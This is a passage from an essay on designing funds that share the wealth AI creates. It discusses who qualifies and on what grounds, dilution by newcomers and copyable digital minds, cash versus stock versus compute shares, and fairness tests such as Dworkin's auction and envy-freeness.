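A claim based on contribution is narrower than one based on common inheritance, because it covers only people whose own work improved a model. In an essay, RadicalxChange describes a proposal from a 2021 internal Anthropic memo, later made public as a lawsuit exhibit. Under the proposal, people who produce data would receive a fraction of the profits from each model they helped train, through equity in proportion to their contribution. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has done this or publicly proposed it.

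RadicalxChange attributes this mainly to bargaining power. A company that paid for its data would be at a disadvantage against rivals that trained on the same material for free. A single writer has nothing to bargain with, and writers who negotiate as a group risk breaking competition law. RadicalxChange wants an exemption that would let rights holders bargain collectively, with binding arbitration if talks fail. Farm cooperatives in the United States have had a similar exemption since 1922.

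Working out what each person contributed is difficult even in principle. Suppose a model would be worth $60 million if trained only on news, $60 million if trained only on fiction, and $100 million if trained on both. Removing either source would reduce the value by $40 million, so paying each source that amount would distribute $80 million and leave $20 million unallocated. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. News adds $60 million if it comes first and $40 million if it comes second, so it gets $50 million, and fiction gets the same.

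Now suppose the two sources are near copies of each other, and the model is worth $60 million with either or both. Removing one would not reduce the model's value, yet the Shapley value gives each $30 million. Most individual authors are in roughly this position, because a large model would be almost as good without any one of them. Whether they have a claim worth paying thus depends on the method. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Thirty sources can form more than a billion combinations, and an exact answer would require the value of a model trained on each. RadicalxChange cites work by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, who suggest rough estimates for broad kinds of data instead. These would use the proportions in which a company mixes its sources and the measured relationship between the amount of data and a model's performance.

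Even an accurate method of measuring contributions would leave many people out. RadicalxChange sees an advantage in paying mainly for data that measurably improves a model, since this would encourage people to produce more of it. But a care worker who has never published anything would get nothing, and neither would most children. Paying for contributions is a sensible way to buy something useful, but it would be a poor way to support everybody. A fund could make such payments before it divides the rest.

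### Loss: why a possible payment is not a payment

Economists often judge a change by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. In the earlier example of an AI company, the company and its customers gained $150 billion a year while workers lost $50 billion in wages. The winners could pay the workers $50 billion and keep $100 billion, so the change passes.

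A change can pass the test whether or not anyone pays the workers, because the test measures whether total gains exceed total losses. That is useful to know, but it gives nobody a claim. If the winners keep everything, the workers are $50 billion poorer, even though the gains were large enough to compensate them.

The test also ignores how much the money matters to each person. Suppose a change gives Kamal another €30,000 a year, about 5% of his income, and costs Ella €10,000, about 35% of hers. The change passes, and so would a second one of the same size, which would leave Ella with €8,250. Some economists defend the test by arguing that over many changes, most people will win more often than they lose. That would be reassuring if the losses fell at random, but they won't if AI keeps replacing the same kinds of work.

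Loss compensation turns the possible payment into an actual one, so its designers have to decide what to compare each person's income with. A translator whose income fell from $50,000 to $30,000 a year has lost $20,000 a year compared with her own past. It is less clear whether the payments should last for two years or until she retires, since she might have changed jobs anyway. A student training to be a translator may have lost a whole career to AI, but he usually gets nothing because he has no earlier salary to compare with.

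Paine also called his payments compensation for a loss, but he measured the loss against what people would have had if nobody had fenced off the land. Since that loss was the same for everybody, so was the payment. A fund could similarly measure the student's loss against what people of his age and training could have expected without AI. This is fairer to the young, but the fund would have to estimate what would have happened in a world that never existed, and applicants would have good reason to exaggerate how well they would have done in it.

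### The list of recipients

After choosing the ground for a claim, a designer must still decide who qualifies. S. 4825 refers to "the American people" and OpenAI's proposal to "every citizen", and these groups differ. If, for illustration, 20 million of the 343 million US residents were not citizens, excluding them would raise everyone else's payment by only about $64, from $1,020 to $1,084, while each excluded person would lose the full $1,020. Using residency instead would exclude a US citizen living in Paris.

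Whether migrants have a claim often depends on the ground chosen. Migrants lose jobs to AI just as citizens do, and their writing is as useful for training, so claims based on loss or contribution should not depend on citizenship. If the fund is an inheritance from humanity, it would belong to migrants wherever they lived. Requiring citizenship or some period of residence becomes reasonable only if the fund is based on membership of a particular society.

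Children have as good a claim to an inheritance as adults, but many schemes make them wait until adulthood. Assuming 73 million US residents are children, paying only adults would give each adult about $1,296, so a couple would receive $2,593 whether or not they had children. If children were paid too, a couple with two children would receive $4,082 and a couple without children would receive $2,041.

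Alaska has already had to argue about such a list in court. In 1976 it amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of its income from oil and other minerals into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. In 1980 the state decided to pay part of the earnings to residents aged 18 or over, with $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. A resident of one year would get $50, and someone who had lived there since 1959 would get $1,050.

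Two residents who had arrived in 1978 sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held the plan unconstitutional. Alaska had argued that longer-term residents deserved more for their past contributions. The Court replied that a state could use the same reasoning to base university tuition and access to student loans and government jobs on length of residence, and so divide its citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". It also quoted an Alaskan legislator who had pointed out that the state could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

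The justices disagreed about what was wrong with Alaska's plan. William Brennan wrote that an 18-year-old born in Alaska is as much a citizen as a 55-year-old, and that length of residence is a poor measure of what anyone has done for the state. Sandra Day O'Connor thought that rewarding past contributions could be reasonable, for example by paying people for years of volunteer work, but she objected that the plan gave people who moved to Alaska from other states a lower status. Both criticisms would apply less to payment for data, which depends on what people have supplied.

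Alaska now pays the same dividend to every eligible resident, including children. The ruling concerned a US state, so it would not directly govern a company's charitable fund or a fund in another country. But it points to a danger in any scheme that ranks people by when they arrived, because later arrivals can never catch up with earlier ones, whatever they do.

### How newcomers dilute a fund

Alaska had another argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court did not really refute. When a state divides a fixed income equally, every newcomer shrinks everyone else's share. Residents who expect to share with a much larger population in twenty years may press the fund to take risks and pay out as much as possible now. Payments that rise with length of residence weaken this incentive. Suppose 100 people who have each lived in a town for ten years divide $100,000 a year, and 100 newcomers arrive. Equal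 division cuts each original resident's payment from $1,000 to $500. If people are paid by years of residence and the newcomers count for one year each, each original resident gets $909 and each newcomer $91. The Court answered only that this argument could not justify larger payments for years before the plan existed. It left open whether Alaska could have counted years from 1980 onwards, though Brennan doubted it.

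People born later dilute a fund in the same way, and they have no vote when it begins. If the managers of a $7 trillion fund divided all of it among today's US residents, each would get about $20,400 and a child born the following year would get nothing. Paying out 5% a year keeps something for that child. If a fund earns a return *r*, pays out a fraction *p* and gains recipients at a rate *n*, then each person's payment grows at a yearly rate of roughly

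*r − p − n*

If an endowment earns 6% a year and pays out 5%, and the population grows by 0.5% a year, each person's payment rises by about 0.5% a year. If the population grew by 3% a year, the payment would fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. But newcomers may also raise the return by doing valuable work, as the builders of Alaska's pipeline did, so payments need not fall as the population grows.

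Guaranteeing a fixed sum moves the risk from the recipients to the fund. Suppose a $7 trillion fund earns 5% a year and promises $1,020 a year to each of 343 million people. Its earnings would just cover the payments, so it could keep the promise forever. If the number of people doubled, it would pay out $700 billion a year while earning $350 billion at first and less each year after that. It would be empty within fifteen years.

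### Recipients who can be copied

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems that have conscious experiences, desires and interests of their own, and so a moral claim to some share. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind quickly and exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow much faster than the human population. If the copies had as strong a claim to a basic income as humans, they could soon exhaust what a government can pay. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Dividing the money according to how much good it does might be even worse for humans, because the cost of keeping a person alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

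Even a small initial number of digital minds could quickly dilute everyone's payment. Suppose one million of them have a claim on the $350 billion, and their number doubles every month. After a year there are about 4.1 billion, each person's payment has fallen from $1,020 to $79, and the copies receive 92% of the money. After two years, everyone gets two cents. The new minds' work might make the fund more valuable, but the fund would also have to double every month to keep up.

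Whether digital minds would have any claim is disputed, and the answer again depends partly on the ground. They have no earlier income to lose, but they might have a strong claim from contribution. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) suggests that well-behaved AI systems may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring to others. An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that the paper it discusses confuses the idea that one digital mind might benefit from resources more than any human with the idea that digital minds might outweigh humans by sheer number. The objection seems fair, but it does not affect the argument about basic income, because enough claimants can exhaust a fund even if each has only an ordinary claim.

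Shulman and Bostrom look for remedies by imagining that humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, societies would surely set limits. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or governments might issue a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

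The same rules can protect a fund. If makers had to divide their own shares with the minds they created, someone who received $1,020 a year and made nine copies would split that ten ways, leaving $102 each, and nobody else would lose anything. With a bond, the maker would pay $20,400 into the fund for each new mind, the amount the $7 trillion fund already holds for each resident. Everyone, including the new mind, could then receive the full $1,020 a year. Steiner supports a related charge on human parents, who would pay into the global fund according to the value of the genes they pass on.

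The bond seems better than having makers split their shares, because a copy does not choose its maker. With splitting, a mind at the end of ten successive doublings gets less than a thousandth of the original share, purely because of how it came into existence. Under the compensation principle, a scheme should correct this kind of disadvantage. A bond avoids it but prevents poor makers from creating anyone. For human parents, that would be a serious restriction and is hardly necessary, since the human population changes slowly enough for a fund to adjust.

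A designer could also reserve part of the fund for humans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, that existing humanity should control about 10% of all accessible resources. A tenth of the $350 billion would give each US resident $102 a year, regardless of the number of digital minds. Such a reserve would favour humans over minds that might have equal moral status and greater need. Shulman and Bostrom consider it defensible as a compromise and compare it to the protection societies already give to minorities who are expensive to support.

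## Choosing the form of the share: money, stock or computing power

Suppose a fund's designers have agreed that Ella should get a share worth €20,000. They could give her the money at once, give her stock that she must keep, or pay her €1,000 a year, which is what €20,000 earns at 5%. They could also give her €1,000 worth of computing power or free services each year. These five options are worth about the same today, but they could leave her in very different positions in twenty years.

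| Form | What Ella can do with it | Who bears the risk | Does it keep pace with growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Spend it on anything | The fund, if it guarantees the amount | Only if a rule ties it to growth |
| One-off grant | Spend or invest all of it | Ella | Only if she invests it well |
| Lasting holding of stock | Spend the dividends | Ella | Yes, if these companies share in the growth |
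| Computing quota | Run AI systems, or sell the time if the rules allow | Ella, since the price of computing changes | Only if it is a percentage of all computing power |
| Free services | Use whatever the provider offers | The provider for costs, Ella for quality | Only if the provider keeps improving them |

If the economy grows by 10% a year, it will be 6.7 times as large after twenty years. A fixed €1,000 a year that began as 2% of the average income would then be 0.3% of it, while stock that grew as fast as the economy would be worth about €134,500 and pay €6,700 a year. But if the companies lost half their value, Ella's dividends would probably fall too, whereas a guaranteed €1,000 would not.

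Free services work more like insurance. If Ella needs an operation that costs €30,000, a free health service provides it, whereas she would have to save her cash income for thirty years to pay for it. A healthy person gets little from the service, and nobody can pay rent with it. The provider also decides what people need.

### When machines earn most of the income

How much these differences matter depends on where income comes from in future. Growiec and colleagues study this with a model in which the economy produces its output *Y* from physical capital *K*, human cognitive work *H* and AI software:

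*Y = F(K, G(H, AI))*

Capital includes chips and robots as well as buildings and older machines. The inner function *G* combines people and AI into a single supply of thinking, which directs the machines. Production requires both machines and thinking, so whichever is scarcer limits output.

People own different amounts of each input. To measure this inequality, Growiec and colleagues take the variance of the logarithm of people's holdings, which depends on ratios and so does not change if everyone's holding doubles. Call it *V*, and let *π* be the share of total income that an input earns. The inequality of everything people own is then

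*π_K²·V_K + π_H²·V_H + π_AI²·V_AI + terms for overlap*

The overlap terms are positive if people who own a lot of one input tend to own a lot of the others, as they do in reality. Growiec and colleagues expect *V* to be smallest for human work and largest for AI.

Suppose *V* is 0.5 for work, 2 for capital and 4 for AI, leaving aside the overlap. If 60% of income comes from work, 35% from capital and 5% from AI, total inequality is 0.18 + 0.245 + 0.01, or about 0.44. Capital income is four times as unequal as work income, but work's larger share of income keeps the total down.

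The outcome depends on whether AI can do every essential task. If some tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and well paid. Capital's share of income settles below 100%, and AI software's share falls towards zero because software becomes plentiful. If AI can do them all, human work is no longer the bottleneck. The scarce input is hardware, because software can be copied onto any suitable chip. Capital's share then tends to 100%, the other terms vanish, and total inequality tends to the inequality of capital alone. In the example, total inequality rises from 0.44 to 2, although nobody's share of any input has changed.

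### Basic income, universal basic capital and token taxes

Universal basic capital gives everyone income-producing assets, so it reduces *V_K* directly. If a scheme halved *V_K* in the example, total inequality would fall by only 0.12 at first, but by 1 once AI could do everything. The holdings also grow with the capital stock, so nobody has to keep voting to raise them. Growiec and colleagues describe one version in which large companies would have to transfer some of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. The companies' contributions could depend on their sales within the country, so that they could not avoid contributing by moving abroad.

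Stock also offers some insurance, because it should do best if wages fall sharply, but the holding has to be large. If AI halved Ella's hourly pay, she would lose €13,125 a year. If it also tripled dividends from 5% of the stock's original value to 15%, she would need €131,250 of stock for the extra dividends to make up the loss, more than six times the share in the example.

Adding the same sum to every income reduces inequality as Growiec and colleagues define it, by the variance of incomes relative to the average. They call a basic income neutral for inequality unless its funding changes who has what, because they say the added sum leaves the variance unchanged, but that is true only of the variance of incomes in euros. If two people with incomes of €20,000 and €80,000 each receive €50,000 from an outside source, the gap between them stays at €60,000, but the ratio of their incomes falls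 from 4 to about 1.9 and the variance of their relative incomes falls from 0.36 to 0.09.

Their larger point still holds, since somebody normally has to pay for a basic income. Suppose €60,000 of the richer person's €80,000 income comes from capital, and none of the poorer person's €20,000 does. A 25% tax on capital income, shared equally, leaves the poorer person with €27,500 and the richer with €72,500. A 25% tax on all income leaves them with the same amounts but has to raise €25,000 instead of €15,000. As capital's share of income grows, a basic income therefore needs to draw on capital and rise with it. A 100% tax on capital income would equalise incomes as completely as equal ownership, though the same few people would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues suspect that a tax would work less well in practice than universal basic capital, because owners could hide assets, move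 them abroad or lobby to hold the payments down.

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, which companies measure and bill in tokens, or small pieces of text. It may reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because AI ownership is so concentrated, but in the economic model the income it taxes later shrinks. Suppose AI software earns 10% of a world income of $100 trillion. A 50% tax on those earnings would raise $5 trillion, or about $610 for each of 8.2 billion people. If world income later reached $500 trillion but software earned only 1% of it, the same tax would raise about $305 per person. If capital earned 95% of that income, a 10% tax on capital's earnings would raise almost $5,800 per person.

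This result depends on separating software from hardware, which a real token tax may not do. The price of a token also pays for chips and electricity, so part of the tax would probably fall on the hardware that stays valuable in the model.

The model has other limits. Growiec and colleagues assume that inputs earn roughly what they contribute to production, that the inequality of each input stays constant without new policies, and that people keep control of AI. They leave out land and energy, and they do not predict the size of any effect or work out how a scheme would change people's saving. The formula also does not work for someone who owns no capital, because zero has no logarithm, and much of the world's population is close to owning none. The model is most useful for showing which input matters most. In a country that is behind in AI, low inequality may be a bad sign. If foreigners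 own the machines, the profits go abroad, and the country's residents are more equal partly because they are poorer.

### Whether people can sell their shares

Growiec and colleagues add the condition that people must not be able to transfer their holdings of universal basic capital or accumulate other people's. If one in twenty of the remaining holders sold all their holdings each year, only 36% of the original holders would still own anything after twenty years. The buyers would mostly be people like Kamal, who can wait for a return.

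Selling may still make sense for the seller. Suppose Ella has €20,000 of stock and a €5,000 debt at 20% interest. Selling a quarter of the stock to repay the debt would cost her €250 a year in dividends and save her €1,000 a year in interest. Even if the stock also rose by 10% a year, she would give up a 15% return to avoid 20% interest. A ban on sales would make her keep both the stock and the debt. Such a ban is hardest on the people with the most urgent needs, whom the scheme may have been meant to help.

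Early sales could cost more than the lost dividends, however. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and households get control of the AI workers according to their wealth when it arrives. Household *i*'s part depends on

*(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ*

where a higher *λ* favours the rich more strongly. Imagine two households with wealth of 10 and 90. If *λ* is 1, the poorer one gets 10% of the AI workers. If *λ* is 2, it gets 1.2%. A grant of 20 to each household beforehand would raise these figures to 21% and 6.9%, but not for a household that had already sold the grant and spent the money.

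Maresca assumes the allocation rule, and the paper does not explain how wealth would secure control. Its logic still suggests giving out capital early, but also that recipients might face growing pressure to sell it. In the model, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Such rates would make it harder for people in debt to keep their stock.

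### Russia's vouchers and Roemer's coupons

Russia tried transferable shares in October 1992, when the government began giving almost every citizen, close to 150 million people, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could bid for shares in state companies, put the voucher into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, wiping out most people's savings, and few people could judge what a voucher might be worth. Many sold theirs, often for less than $20. Others put theirs into investment funds that collapsed or turned out to be frauds. By the late 1990s, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's oil and metals industries.

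The sale of vouchers was only one cause. The rules also let managers and workers buy a majority of their own company on favourable terms, and managers often gained control of the workers' shares. From 1995, the government let a few banks take large stakes in some of the most valuable companies in return for loans. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that. But the case shows that distributing shares equally may achieve little if people receive them when they are desperate for cash.

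In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed a way to stop such sales. Growiec and colleagues see his scheme as similar to today's universal basic capital. Every citizen would receive the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood, and these would be the only means of buying company shares. Shareholders could exchange one company's shares for another's at coupon prices and would receive dividends in money, but they could not sell shares or coupons for cash. When they died, their shares would go back to the state. Kamal could not use his €8 million to buy extra shares, and Ella could still move her coupons out of a badly run company.

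People could get around such a rule. Kamal might pay Ella €8,000 now for a promise to hand over her dividends for the next twenty years, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such contracts. Shareholders who want cash could also favour companies that sell their factories and pay out the proceeds as dividends. The rule would also still leave Ella unable to clear her debt.

A compromise would be to let people sell only to the fund, at the market price. The fund could then give the stock to people who have just come of age. Ella could pay off her debt without adding to Kamal's holdings, although she would own less afterwards and the fund would need enough cash to buy from everyone who wanted to sell. It may also make sense to let people sell only part of their share, such as a quarter. If the share is large enough to matter, I expect most holders' emergencies to cost less than the whole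 share is worth.

### Accounts for children in the United States

The largest capital grants now under way are Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the United States created for children in 2025. The White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz describing their purpose as "making every child and every American a capitalist". Nearly 70 million children have one. Tronco's *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (2026) reports that the Treasury enrolled more than 60 million of them automatically, but that parents must claim an account before they can manage it. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) puts the total at more than $9 billion at the start of December, which works out at about $130 per child.

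The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Older children do not qualify, though the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan are giving $250 each to 25 million of them in areas that are not especially rich. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026), a report for Congress, notes that the equal $1,000 reduces wealth inequality, while the tax advantages and family contributions favour households that can afford to save. At the 7% return the report uses in its comparison, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, or to about $173,000 if the family also adds $5,000 every year.

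Almost nobody can withdraw money from the accounts before the year the child turns 18. After that, withdrawals before age 59½ may incur an extra 10% tax, with exceptions for education, a first home and some emergencies. This is much looser than Roemer's lifetime ban on sales, since an 18-year-old with debts could cash in the whole account.

In October 2026 Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) put the gift at roughly $10.8 billion, about 1% of Musk's holding. On 25 November Musk doubled the promise to two shares per child, one from him and one from the company. By then the stock had fallen about 13%, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026)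 values the two shares at about $255 per child.

SpaceX will issue new stock for its half, which dilutes existing owners by about 0.5%. Musk will still control roughly 82% of the votes. Families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years or until the end of the child's growth period, whichever comes first, so they bear the risk of a single company until then. The accounts' ordinary investments must track a broad index of US stocks.

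Musk has also promised another share every year. If he kept that promise for 18 years, a newborn would collect 18 of these shares and a 17-year-old perhaps one. Lin notes that neither Musk nor SpaceX has explained how the yearly gift would work.

### A share of computing power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in May 2024 that people might receive computing power instead of cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that under "universal basic compute", "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they can use, resell or donate. TechSpot reports that he gave no further detail, so a slice could mean a fixed amount or a percentage.

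Suppose Ella receives 500 hours a year on a chip that rents for €2 an hour. If the price falls by a third each year, the resale value of her yearly quota will drop from €1,000 to €132 after five years. Better AI models may let her do more with each hour, but selling the quota will cover less of her rent. A fixed percentage of the world's computing power would instead grow as companies built more chips. If Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware will earn most of the income, this kind of share would be close to universal basic capital.

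If people can resell their quotas easily, a quota is mostly a cash income that rises and falls with the price of computing. Ella sells hers for €1,000, and Kamal uses his to cut his company's computing bill by €1,000. Quotas and cash differ more when computing is scarce. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman warns that a shortage would raise prices so that AI "kind of goes to rich people", and he wants to prevent this by building far more capacity. With resaleable quotas, the rich would still buy most of the computing, but they would have to buy some of it from everyone else. A ban on resale would guarantee each person some use of AI, but chips would sit idle whenever quota holders had nothing to run.

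People who sell this year's computing time still keep next year's, so resale need not concentrate ownership as the resale of Russia's vouchers did. The rules would have to stop people from selling many years in advance. Small sellers might also get a poor price from the few companies that buy computing on a large scale. A government could avoid this by auctioning permits to build chips and robots and paying everyone an equal dividend from the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues also examine this proposal and consider it harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies would have to buy the permits before they built anything.

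## Starting from equal shares, and why unequal ability is a problem

Once the designers of a fund have chosen the form of the share, the simplest rule is to give everybody the same amount. But if people want different things, identical shares leave some goods with people who have little use for them. Trade can solve that problem, but it can't make up for differences in ability, and the rules meant to do so have their own problems.

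### Trading from equal budgets

Ana and Ben are to share 10 units of computing power and 10 units of land. A unit of computing power is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, while a unit of land is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. If they split each good down the middle, both have something worth 15 + 5 = 20 to them. This division is envy-free, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. (Economists use "envy" only for this preference. It has nothing to do with resentment.)

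The split is fair but wasteful, because Ana and Ben would each value their share at 30 if Ana had all the computing power and Ben had all the land. They can reach that allocation without anyone knowing their tastes in advance. The fund gives each of them €10 and sells both goods at €1 a unit. Ana buys 10 units of computing power, Ben buys 10 units of land, and nothing is left over. Each would value the other's purchases at only 10, so neither envies the other, and the result is still fair.

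The same reasoning applies to any number of people and goods. Everybody has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. The result is a competitive equilibrium, so it is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

Envy-freeness alone does not determine a single division. Ana could have all the computing power and 3 units of land, which would give her 33 and leave Ben with 21. Ben would value her bundle at only 19, so he would not envy her, and the division would still be efficient. Equal budgets rule out this division, but the envy test does not. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, describes a similar problem in auctions. Two sets of prices can both leave two people free of envy, although each person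 is happier under a different set, and the envy test gives no reason to choose between them.

### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin based his theory of equality on trade from equal budgets. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, describes Dworkin's 1981 thought experiment. Shipwreck survivors reach a desert island, and each gets the same number of clamshells to bid for its resources. Dworkin counts the division as equal only if, once it is complete, nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle. Bidding makes people pay more for things that others also want, so somebody who insists on the best beach has fewer clamshells left for everything else.

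The test also takes account of work. If one islander grows a large crop by farming twelve hours a day, the others envy the farmer in Dworkin's sense only if they would want the crop together with the twelve hours of work. Someone who would rather spend the day swimming does not envy the farmer, even if they would like to have the crop.

The auction works best when the goods are easy to divide. If the island has a single spring that everybody wants more than everything else combined, they will all bid all their clamshells for it, and the others will envy whoever gets it. The islanders could avoid this if they sold the water by the litre. A fund that owns a single data centre can likewise sell computing time by the hour.

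### What happens when the budget includes ability

The auction equalises what people can buy, but their endowments also include their ability to earn. Suppose that Ana can earn €10 an hour and Ben €5, that each has 10 hours a day, and that there is no fund yet. Both care equally about leisure and consumption, in the sense that each would spend half of any budget on each. (Multiplying a person's consumption by their hours of leisure gives a measure of satisfaction with this property.)

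Ana's time is worth €100 per ten-hour day and Ben's €50. If ability counts as part of the endowment, equal endowments give each of them a budget of €75. Each must then buy leisure at their own wage, because an hour off costs them an hour's earnings. Each spends €37.50 on consumption and €37.50 on leisure, which buys Ana only 3.75 hours off and Ben 7.5.

In practice, Ana works 6.25 hours, earns €62.50 and pays €25 of it to Ben. Ben works 2.5 hours and earns €12.50. They consume the same amount, but Ana has half as much free time, so she envies him. Equal budgets no longer prevent envy because the two face different prices for leisure, €10 an hour for Ana and €5 for Ben.

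Even if Ana consumed nothing, her €75 would buy only 7.5 hours of leisure, and she would have to work the other 2.5 hours to pay Ben his €25. Ben could take the whole day off and still have €25 to spend. If Ana became more able and her wage doubled to €20, both budgets would rise to €125. Hers would then buy at most 6.25 hours off, so she would be worse off if she cared mainly about free time.

Dworkin argued that including people's labour in the auction would lead to "the slavery of the talented". In his example, which Brown retells, an islander named Adrian could be a very productive farmer but would rather write mediocre poetry. Other islanders would bid a great deal for the right to his labour. If he outbid them, he would spend most of his clamshells on his own time and have little left to live on. If he lost, somebody else would decide how he spent his days. Either way, he would envy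 an islander with no gift for farming, whose time nobody else wanted.

Some philosophers reply that Adrian merely has an expensive taste. He likes to use valuable time for something nobody will pay for, and he should bear the cost, as a lover of champagne would. Brown answers on Dworkin's behalf that choosing one's work is a basic part of living one's own life, and that people have a right to enough liberty to do so. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) sides with the critics. It denies that the auction would enslave the talented in particular or make them envy the untalented, and it argues that leaving labour out creates an inequality that an egalitarian cannot justify.

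"Slavery" is too strong a word for Ana's position, since she owes €25 a day and can choose how to earn it. But the critics have to explain why she should work more than twice as long as Ben for the same consumption. Both her higher wage and the higher price she pays for an hour off are due to luck.

### Why there may be no fair and efficient division

If Ana transferred about €12 a day instead of €25, neither would envy the other. She would work 5.6 hours and consume about €44, while Ben would work 3.8 hours and consume about €31. Each would be equally happy with either bundle, and the division would also be efficient.

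This solution exists because Ana and Ben have the same tastes. In 1974 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that when people differ in both ability and tastes, there may be no division that is efficient and envy-free. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give a short proof with four people.

Two of the four are able and can each produce €100 by working for a day. The other two are unable to produce anything. In each pair, one person is eager and would work for a day in return for €25, while the other is reluctant and would want €50. Efficiency requires both unable people to rest and both able people to work, since each able person produces more than they would want in return for working.

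The two workers do the same work, so they must receive the same amount, or one would envy the other. The two people who rest must also receive equal amounts. The only remaining choice is the size of the gap between a worker's income and a resting person's.

If the gap is less than €25, the eager worker would rather rest, and if it is more, the eager person who cannot work envies the workers. The gap must therefore be exactly €25 for the two eager people, but by the same reasoning it must be exactly €50 for the two reluctant people. No gap satisfies all four, and adding money to the fund would not help, because the argument does not depend on the total.

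The impossibility depends on who has which tastes. If both able people were eager and both unable people were reluctant, any gap between €25 and €50 would work. Fleurbaey and Maniquet mention a general result of this kind for societies where less productive people are also less willing to work, but they consider the condition very demanding. Many people would love to work but can't find an employer who will hire them.

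Fleurbaey and Maniquet conclude that envy-freeness is too demanding. It requires both equal results for people with the same tastes but different abilities, which is a form of the compensation principle, and equal treatment of people with the same ability but different tastes. These requirements conflict in the four-person example because it includes every combination of taste and ability.

### The same example when AI does most of the work

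Now suppose that AI has pushed Ana's wage down to €1 an hour and Ben's to €0.50, and that a fund pays out €150 a day. Their time is worth €15 a day, so together they have €165 to share, or €82.50 each. Half of that budget would buy Ana more than 40 hours of leisure, and Ben even more, but each has only 10 hours a day, so both stop working. Ana pays €10 for her leisure and consumes €72.50, while Ben pays €5 and consumes €77.50.

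The charge for talent has almost vanished. Ana now gets €2.50 less than an equal split of the fund would give her, whereas before she paid Ben €25 of the €62.50 she earned. She still envies him slightly, and with some reason, since she is paying for a talent that neither of them uses. The simplest remedy is to ignore talent and give each €75. At that income, neither wants to work at the wages on offer, so equal division is now both efficient and envy-free. Fleurbaey and Maniquet likewise think that equal sharing is the only reasonable division in an economy where nobody can produce anything.

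A large fund is not enough to produce this result. If wages stayed at €10 and €5 and the fund paid out €250, both people would again stop working, but Ana would consume €100 and Ben €150. Once nobody works, the gap is ten hours multiplied by the difference in their wages, so it shrinks only if wages converge. A larger fund leaves the gap unchanged but makes it smaller relative to their total consumption.

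The conclusion also changes if AI makes some people's work more valuable. If Ana's wage doubled to €20 while Ben's fell to €0.50, a fund of €150 would make each budget €177.50. Ana would work about 5.6 hours and consume €88.75, while Ben would do no work and consume €172.50. In Growiec and colleagues' economic model, human work stays scarce and well paid as long as some essential tasks need people. If only a few people can do those tasks, counting ability as part of the endowment would be harder on them than it would be today.

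The example depends just as much on two other assumptions. The first is that Ana and Ben own the €150 in common, because it is in the fund. If a third person owned it, lower wages would make both of them poor. The second is that ability matters only for the wage it earns. People also use their abilities for many things that nobody pays for, and a chronic illness does not become easier to live with when everyone's wages fall.

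There is another reason to expect the conflict to weaken as machines replace workers. Labour causes trouble because people can either sell their time or enjoy it, whereas a computer chip's idle time has no direct use to anyone. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, proves that under standard assumptions, efficient and envy-free divisions exist if the inputs to production have no direct use for consumers. Kranich nevertheless thinks envy-freeness is the wrong test of fairness in such an economy and proposes two others. One reason to doubt the test is that comparing what people consume ignores who supplied the inputs, which matters to anyone who thinks contributing gives people a claim.

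### Leaving talent out of the budget

The easiest way to avoid enslaving the talented is to share external resources equally and let people keep what they earn. Fleurbaey and Maniquet attribute this "equal wealth" rule to the economist Hal Varian. Without a fund, Ana and Ben each work 5 hours, and Ana consumes €50 while Ben consumes €25. Now Ben envies Ana, because she gets twice as much for the same hours. The rule does not compensate for differences in ability, so it appeals mainly to people who think talents belong entirely to their owners, or who expect wages to stop mattering.

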